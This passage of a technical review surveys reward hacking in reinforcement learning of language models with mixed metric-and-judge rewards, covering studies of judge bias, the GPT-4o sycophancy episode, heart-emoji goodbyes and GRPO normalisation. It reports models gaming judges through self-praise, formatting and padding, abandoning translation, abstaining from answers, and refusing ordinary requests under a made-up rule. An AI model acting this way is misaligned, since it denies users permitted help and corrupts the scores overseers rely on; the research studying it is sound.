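An answer below the band gets no bonus because it is a less natural reply than the model used to give under the same constraints. An answer above the band gets no reward at all because it is more predictable than the model's ordinary unconstrained reply, which suggests repetition. Occasionally the sampled ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁, in which case the policy keeps v for answers up to ℓ₁ and gets nothing for answers beyond it.

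Each bound turned out to be necessary. The following results are for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without the reasoning stage.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Judged quality (of 10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
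| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF reached 34.64% for constraint satisfaction and 4.59 for quality. It kept the original quality and a little under half of the checker-only gain in constraint satisfaction. It is unclear how much of the rest of that gain was worth having, since many of the extra passes came from answers like "config".

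The obvious alternative, a larger KL penalty, protects quality but also blocks useful learning, because it penalizes every departure from the starting model's behaviour, including those that the constraints require. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty on the smallest model until quality was back at 3.98, constraint satisfaction had improved only from 22.22% to 23.00%. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a KL penalty still fell for the traps at a high rate.

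CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers requests well, because that model's own replies set both bounds. A model that answers badly would get a bonus for continuing to answer badly. The experiments also stop at 8 billion parameters, and the frontier models that prompted the work are far larger.

### Likelihood against two judges

Yoon and colleagues also tested their method against judges. Based on Pyatkin's bonus, they added 0.1 to the reward of any answer that satisfied at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. The judge was the model's starting copy in one version and a stronger model with 30 billion parameters in the other.

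On IFBench, training with the stronger judge produced the best quality ratings. The Tülu model scored 5.43, against 5.23 with CALIF, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering scored 5.32, against 4.95. CALIF satisfied more constraints in both cases. The final ratings came from a different model than the training bonus, but both used the same judge prompt. The ratings are therefore not a fully held-out evaluation for the judge-trained models, whereas CALIF was trained without that prompt.

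Benchmarks with their own scoring criteria give a fairer comparison. These are the results for the Tülu model on three of them:

| Reward | AdvancedIF, all criteria met (%) | FollowBench, all constraints met (%) | ComplexBench, usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| Checkers only | 28.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Checkers and self-judge | 30.2 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Checkers and stronger judge | 28.9 | 63.3 | 55.7 |
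| CALIF | 32.9 | 67.9 | 58.6 |

Using either judge gave better results than using no judge on all three benchmarks, but on FollowBench and usefulness, neither returned the model to its score before training. CALIF beat both judges. The results were closer for the Qwen3 model. The stronger judge narrowly beat CALIF on AdvancedIF, 46.9 to 46.2, but with that judge the model's FollowBench score fell from 67.7 to 66.1.

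This comparison is too limited to show that likelihood beats judges. It covers two models, and it gave answers a bonus of 0.1 for passing the judge and no penalty for failing, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues used +1 and −0.5. A judge can also have a stronger effect on the reward as a gate. Guo and colleagues required an answer to pass both the checks and a judge's test of whether it did what the user wanted. They report that the judge's test cut the rate of trapped answers from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without it, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval but often fell for the traps, so its high benchmark score was misleading.

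### A legal model that stops answering

Constraint checkers at least measure something the user asked for. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately chose metrics that only make a text look expert. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with the reward

R = 1.0·(citations) + 0.7·(legal jargon) + 0.3·(length)

where each count is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at three in either direction. There was no judge and no reward for being right.

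The reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7 while the correctness score stayed flat near zero. But accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a proper final answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The correctness score did not reflect this drop because it gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero.

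Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is optimal when the reward depends only on surface features that take no effort to produce. They acknowledge that the token limit may instead have cut the answers off. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and the instructions put the answer on the last line. The length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold, so the model wrote up to the limit. That still games the same reward, but it does not show that the model had learned to avoid commitment. A test with a higher limit would settle which explanation is right. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but that figure rests on about 35 answers from a single training run, and in a smaller test set only one of five answers was right.

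Length had the smallest weight of the three features but changed the most, from 107 words to 193. This fits Hennessy and Goodhart's point that how hard a feature is to inflate matters as well as its weight, since adding words is very easy for a language model.

Sahoo and Shenk calculate how large a correctness term would have to be to help. If the text stays the same and there is room for one more line, any positive weight makes it worth adding a correct answer. But a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the surface features, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. Correctness would therefore have to be worth more than roughly 2 points before a short right answer could compete with a long empty one. They did not test this. A judged score with a modest weight would presumably be too small to close that gap, and the judge might rate legal padding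 highly.

Tightening the metric is not an easy fix either. All 12 case names the researchers extracted from one set of the trained model's responses passed their formal check for whether a citation looked plausible. The most common, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. A lookup in a database of real cases would be a better basis for the reward.

### Hearts and thumbs in deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have another kind of metric, the buttons that users press. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, so the researchers trained a model to predict the chance of a heart and used its prediction as a reward. Two judges, reward models for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart prediction had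 a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three tasks in one training run and did not add up scores for the same reply.)

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so repeatedly, even when the user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

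Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only when the heart signal had a weight of 0.3, and they consider trying several weights an effective way to limit it. This seems to help, but the goodbyes had already almost tripled at 0.1, so the smaller weight only made the habit less conspicuous. At 0.3, the habit appeared even though the helpfulness judge had more than twice the weight of the heart signal. The team suggests that rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high might work better.

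The best-known case of this kind is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believed that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

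Adding a term to a sum can do this even if nobody changes the old weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the new thumbs signal a weight of 0.25. A reply that loses 0.1 on the primary reward would have scored lower before the change, but now it scores higher if it gains more than 0.4 on predicted approval. Agreeing with people can raise approval, since they sometimes approve of being agreed with. OpenAI published no weights, called its account an early assessment and named other possible contributors, including changes to the model's memory and fresher training data. The episode fits the pattern of a mixed reward whose balance had shifted, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the thumbs signal.

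OpenAI's tests before release looked good. In one, the company tried the model on a small group of users and compared measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just rewarded those same ratings, so a good result could be expected whether or not the replies had improved. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users liked the model.

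## How do models game the judged part?

A policy can raise its judged score without improving its answers, much as ChatGPT pleased the users who rated it by flattering them. A judged score is the sum of true quality q, the judge's bias B and random noise ε. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* counts a policy as hacking when average B rises while average q stays flat or falls.

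### Why training collects bias and not noise

If the judged score is the whole reward, the update rule from the first section gives an average push of

E[q · ∇ log π] + E[B · ∇ log π] + E[ε · ∇ log π]

The term with q raises true quality, and the term with B makes answers that the judge overrates more likely. The term with ε is zero if the noise does not depend on the answer, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers. Such noise makes single steps less accurate and slows learning, but it does not push the policy in any particular direction. Grading each answer k times and averaging the scores divides the variance of ε by k but does not change B, because all k gradings share that error.

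Several recent papers on automatic graders distinguish systematic errors from random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on some property of the answer, such as its format, but cannot learn to trigger a random one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts findings that training tolerates a fair amount of grader noise with findings that systematic errors delay training, stall it or make it collapse.

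Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested how far each type of grader error spreads. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised the grader's individual mistakes, which did no harm on new questions.

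Judge errors that followed a pattern did spread to new questions. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that weren't in the training set. To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve by hand. The model refused to name 5% of such capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

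Using several judges helps only if they have different biases. In the same study, a majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained with that vote lost 85% and 95% of the category. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaged the scores that four models, including the policy itself, gave to solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

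### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played*, a blog post by Su (2026), describes one of the clearest examples, which came up by accident in a set of 16 training runs with four models and four mixes of training tasks. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with GPT-4o comparing its answers to the reference answers. Su tracked progress on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions that GPT-4o also graded. The model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more.

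The model had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its responses correct, but only 6.7% of all its responses contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. Of the responses that GPT-4o marked correct, 85% did not contain it. (The post's opening summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but its table shows a share of all responses. The post does not explain why the sample's 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.)

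Training had changed the layout of the model's responses, which were now longer and had headings, bullet points, bold text and an invented background section. Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the untrained model's responses without changing the answers, and their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Grading noise cannot explain the trained model's inflated score, because the share of its responses marked correct stayed between 32% and 34% over five gradings.

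Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because 15 of the 16 runs with the old instructions had also looked normal.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody can observe q and B separately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* gets round this by adding a bias of its own. One judge scores the answer as usual, and a second judge only looks for a particular feature. The reward is

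j + α·b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were certain words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed layout. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on two tasks, instruction following and health questions, with one feature at a time. It exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

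| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training | Same training without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

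Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on the health test, so four of the six runs made it worse. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both tasks, so the absence of gaming in the first few hundred steps is weak evidence that it won't appear later.

How soon the policy learned to use a feature depended on how the feature related to answer quality early in training. It quickly picked up features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Self-praise was less common in good answers, so training for quality discouraged it at first.

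The same study tested whether a language model could spot the hacking from training logs that contained only the prompts, criteria, answers and total scores. An agent that could choose which steps to inspect and run its own calculations found all six cases, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at 16 evenly spaced steps, one at a time, missed three of the six. Real judges have many biases at once, which would probably make the hacking harder for the agent to detect than it was here.

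### Which flaw does a policy find first?

A list of a judge's weaknesses does not tell a developer which one a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that it depends on the policy as well, since training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They define a flaw's *exposure* as

exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers sampled per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the flaw, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of rewarded bad answers to expect per step at the start of training.

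Suppose training samples 256 answers per step. The judge accepts flaw A 61% of the time and flaw B 90% of the time, but the policy produces A in 2% of its answers and B in only 0.5%. The exposures are

- A: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1
- B: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2

Flaw A is rewarded almost three times as often as flaw B, although an audit of the judge alone would identify B as the bigger danger. If a flaw takes over after about 400 rewarded answers, A would take about 130 steps at its initial rate and B about 350. In practice both would take fewer, because each reward makes the flaw more common.

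The two acceptance rates come from one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, and the other figures are close to theirs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges, and looked for 14 known types of worthless answer, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The model almost never wrote these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained them at various rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in 2. In six further runs, they planted just two flaws, one more frequent and the other accepted more often. The model exploited the one with the higher exposure in all six.

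All the exploitation happened on hard problems. If the judge accepts a share p of the eight answers in a GRPO group, each accepted answer gets an advantage (its normalised reward) of √(7(1 − p)/(8p)), which is about 1.9 at p = 0.2 and 0.7 at p = 0.65. Training therefore reinforces a trick much more strongly when it works on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens later in training. In three of the four runs where the rarer flaw had the higher acceptance rate, it overtook the more common flaw before training ended. Exposure also covers only the flaws someone thought to look for. An audit using stray symbols, for instance, would have missed the preference for formatting that Su's model exploited. The experiments also used one small policy with planted habits.

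### Do better judges solve the problem?

Stronger judges help prevent gaming. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, using judges of different strengths that did not see the correct answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model began with 33% accuracy on held-out problems. After 150 steps with a weak 1-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted all of the model's answers, but only 2% were right. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy was still 33%. The stronger judge therefore prevented the drop in accuracy, but the model's mathematics did not measurably improve. This lack of improvement may not be due to the judge, because rewarding answers that were actually correct gave this model no clear gain either.

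For open-ended tasks, the judge usually works from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for the prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in the judged score. The judge may misapply a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three frontier models regrade the answers with the same rubrics.

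The study measured misapplied criteria as the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last checkpoint that all three frontier models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The two judges made the same sorts of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

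The strong judge helped much less with qualities the rubrics left out. With the rubric, the frontier models preferred the medically trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right, so the reward favored adding material.

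Mahmoud and colleagues checked their frontier models against human experts only on individual criteria, and did not ask people which whole answers they preferred. If those models favour short answers, the 78.4% is too high. The loss of factual correctness is harder to explain by such a preference. Overall quality fell about half as much in training with the strong judge as with the weak one, so the better judge was still worth using.

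In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The training judge's score on new questions climbed to 72%. A stronger judge's score rose at first, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would be rewarded every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell 16 to 18 points from its peak instead of 21.5, so most of the decline remained.

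### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this using GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud's study, as the standard of quality. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. Some gave only a score, while others also learned to imitate its written reasoning. Each Qwen3 model then served as the only judge for training three policies.

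Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up gaming it. The training judge's scores rose towards 9 while the scores given by GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed the gaming, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the scores given by GPT-OSS-120B kept rising too, so the training appeared to work.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a made-up rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behavior. GPT-4.1 also gave them high marks as the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

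The usual check on a judge is its agreement with trusted scores on a fixed set of answers, but this did not predict how training would turn out. Agreement was 87.8 out of 100 for the largest direct judge and 85.9 for the small reasoning judge, yet GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell for policies trained with the first and rose sharply for those trained with the second. Another reasoning judge of the same small size, which was not trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, reached 85.1, and its policies showed the ordinary pattern of gaming. Perhaps training the small judge on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also gave it the same weaknesses, so that tricks policies learned against the small judge worked on GPT-OSS-120B too.

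This is a problem for anyone who uses a second judge as the held-out evaluation. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the model is gaming the training judge. If both rise, either the answers have improved or the two judges share a weakness. In this case, a person had to read the outputs to find out which.

### What a smaller weight on the judge can do

In the mixed reward w·m + (1 − w)·(q + B + ε), suppose a trick adds b to the judge's bias, lowers true quality by d and lowers the metric by c. It raises the total reward if

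(1 − w)·(b − d) > w·c

A large w therefore deters tricks that also lower the metric score. A refusal, for example, would fail most constraint checks. If a trick doesn't lower the metric score, c = 0 and the condition no longer depends on w. Adding a line of self-praise to an answer that still meets its word limit therefore raises the reward whenever b is greater than d, at any w below 1. With b = 0.10, d = 0.04 and w = 0.9, the gain is small but positive, at 0.006.

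The closest experimental test is the planted-bias study, which varied the size of the bonus α. On health questions with the word preference, hacking began at step 70 with α = 1, at step 91 with α = 0.5 and at step 133 with α = 0.3, so cutting the bonus by 70% nearly doubled the time before hacking began. Once hacking had started, it spread about as fast at each α, taking 20, 18 and 29 steps respectively to go from 20% to 60% of answers. Reducing α does less harm than reducing a judge's weight, because it leaves the useful part of the score unchanged.

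A KL penalty changes this somewhat, because it limits where the policy ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a trick that lowers neither quality nor the metric score by exp((1 − w)·b/β). With b = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that factor is about 148 at w = 0.5 and about 2.7 at w = 0.9. The lower judge weight makes the trick far less common, but it equally suppresses a real improvement that raises q by 0.5. Because more of the reward now depends on the metric, the policy also has more to gain from gaming the metric.

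Correcting the judge requires information from outside the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a grader accepts, and they use separate audits of correctness to correct the training. A few audits may help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the true answer on 10% of the training problems, the late collapse disappeared. When they showed it on only 1%, accuracy fell slightly. Their problems were school mathematics, where the true answer is a number already on record.

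## Why can the stated weights differ from the ones training applies?

A reward component's *effective weight*, its actual influence on the training updates, depends on its stated weight, how much its scores vary among the sampled answers, and how easily the policy can raise those scores. Cutting the judge's stated weight from 0.5 to 0.1 may therefore not reduce its influence fivefold.

### How the larger spread takes over

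For the reward R = w·m + (1 − w)·j, GRPO gives an answer the advantage

A = (R − R̄)/σ = [w·(m − m̄) + (1 − w)·(j − j̄)]/σ

where the bars mark group averages and σ is the standard deviation of R within the group. If every answer gets the same score on a component, that component cancels out, whatever its weight.

An answer that is one standard deviation above average on the metric and average with the judge has an advantage of w·σₘ/σ, where σₘ is the metric's standard deviation. An answer that is average on the metric and one standard deviation above average with the judge has an advantage of (1 − w)·σⱼ/σ, where σⱼ is the judged score's standard deviation. Each component's influence is therefore proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. If w = 0.5 and a group of leaflets has a standard deviation of 0.20 in readability and 0.05 in judged score, readability has four times the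 influence. The designer would have to set w = 0.2 to make the two equal.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version. Let R be the sum of R₁ to R_K, with any stated weights already multiplied in, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation of Rᵢ. For very large groups,

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σ·σᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances between Rᵢ and the other components. The proof is short. The covariance of Rᵢ with A is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ, and A has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by σᵢ gives the correlation.

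For independent components, Xᵢ = 0 and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ = √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.10, so the correlations are 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98. The second component accounts for 96% of the variance in the advantage, even though both have the same stated weight.

The mismatch can get worse if the components conflict. If the same two components have a correlation of −0.5, their covariance is −2.5. Then σ = √21 ≈ 4.58, and the first component's correlation with the advantage is (1 − 2.5)/4.58 ≈ −0.33. Answers that do better on that component tend to get lower advantages, even though its stated weight is positive.

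None of this changes the relative weight of the two scores, w/(1 − w). Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that all answers in a group share the same denominator, so the relative weights in the numerator stay as the designer set them. The spread of each score determines which one decides most of the comparisons, and therefore what the policy mostly learns. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division by σ, but this doesn't change the correlations.

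### A translation model that stops translating

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation. Their reward was an unweighted sum of BLEURT, a trained model that scores translation quality, and jReadability, a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. BLEURT serves as the judge here. Both scores run roughly from 0 to 1, but the spread of jReadability was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT across four types of text and three models.

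Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding:

A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ)/σᵢ

With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is about 0.71 for two rewards. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with the original models' on accuracy and readability. These comparisons were not part of the reward.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against original |
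|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen 3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Llama trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to avoid Japanese altogether. When asked to translate a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, the model returned a shorter sentence in English. That output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT, a total of 1.09.

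So the English sentence had the higher summed reward, and GRPO was optimising the reward the designers had written. Normalising the two scores separately reduces the English sentence's advantage but may not reverse it. If the spreads measured for Llama on news texts are a rough guide, the English sentence gains 2.9 standard deviations in readability and loses 1.9 on BLEURT, so it still scores higher overall.

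Fixing the metric helped about as much as switching to MO-GRPO. In a similar experiment with Chinese, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language. The share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and their win rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%.

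They also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured beforehand on older data. This prevented the gaming too, so the scale of the rewards seems to matter more than normalising afresh in every group. A designer could get the same effect by choosing stated weights that account for the standard deviations, though these differ between types of text and may change during training.

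The correlations are only part of the explanation. Dr. GRPO has the same correlations as GRPO but had a higher win rate in four of the five translation comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO improved readability without lowering BLEURT.

### What normalising the sum hides

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA identified a different problem with normalising the sum when they introduced GDPO in January 2026. Suppose the policy samples two answers per prompt, and each answer can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. The totals are 0 and 1 for one pair of answers, and 0 and 2 for another. The standard deviation of two totals is their difference divided by √2, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 for both pairs. An answer that is better on both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that is better on only one.

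GDPO normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does. Two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 still get advantages of ±0.71, because only one reward differs between them. Answers with totals of 0 and 2 now get ±1.41, because both rewards differ. GDPO then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Normalising each reward separately does not restore every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each answer totals 1. They state that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages. Each reward's normalised values are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when the weights are equal.

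In NVIDIA's experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and GDPO also produced more outputs in the right format. In mathematics, the model was rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME, a hard competition benchmark, after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO greatly shortened the model's answers without improving its accuracy on AIME or reducing it much.

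Later comparisons are less consistent. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling and mathematics experiments, and Hu and colleagues compared the methods on coding. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained base models, with no earlier instruction training, on mathematics with a length limit.

| Comparison | Model | Accuracy with GRPO on the sum | Accuracy with GDPO |
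|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.5% | 50.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.3% | 14.7% |

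In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics runs, GDPO was slightly less accurate than GRPO on all three models at step 50 but exceeded the length limit less often, so the two methods balanced accuracy and length differently. In tool calling, GDPO improved both accuracy and format.

The collapse in Jiang and colleagues' runs is harder to explain. GDPO left both models far less accurate than before training, though almost all their answers met the length limit. Separate normalisation probably did not cause this by itself, because the same method without the final rescaling across the batch reached 38.8% and 45.4% accuracy. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving out that rescaling occasionally made training fail.

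### Why easy components come first

Even when two reward components have equal spreads, a policy can learn one much faster than the other. In NVIDIA's mathematics runs, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps with either method, while its correctness score dropped at first. With the 7-billion-parameter version, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25.

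Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain this with a simple model of the incentive that led Yuan and colleagues' model to give short wrong answers. A policy can take a shortcut that always earns the easy reward and also earns the hard one with probability η. Or it can make a serious attempt, which earns both rewards with probability η and otherwise earns the hard one alone with probability ρ. If each reward is worth 1, the expected totals are

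- shortcut: 1 + η
- serious attempt: 2η + (1 − η)·ρ

The shortcut's total reward exceeds a serious attempt's by (1 − η)·(1 − ρ), which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut earns 1.10 and a serious attempt earns 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update then leads to the shortcut from any starting policy. In their calculation for these values, the policy starts with 45% serious attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% outputs that earn nothing. Serious attempts become more common at first, but the shortcut then replaces them. Early progress on the hard reward therefore does not show that the balance is right.

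GRPO can cancel a lower weight on the easy reward when a prompt is hard, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, half are short, and the reward for being short has weight v. The rewards are v and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both v/2. The short answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether v is 0.5 or 0.01, so lowering v doesn't weaken the push towards short wrong answers on that prompt.

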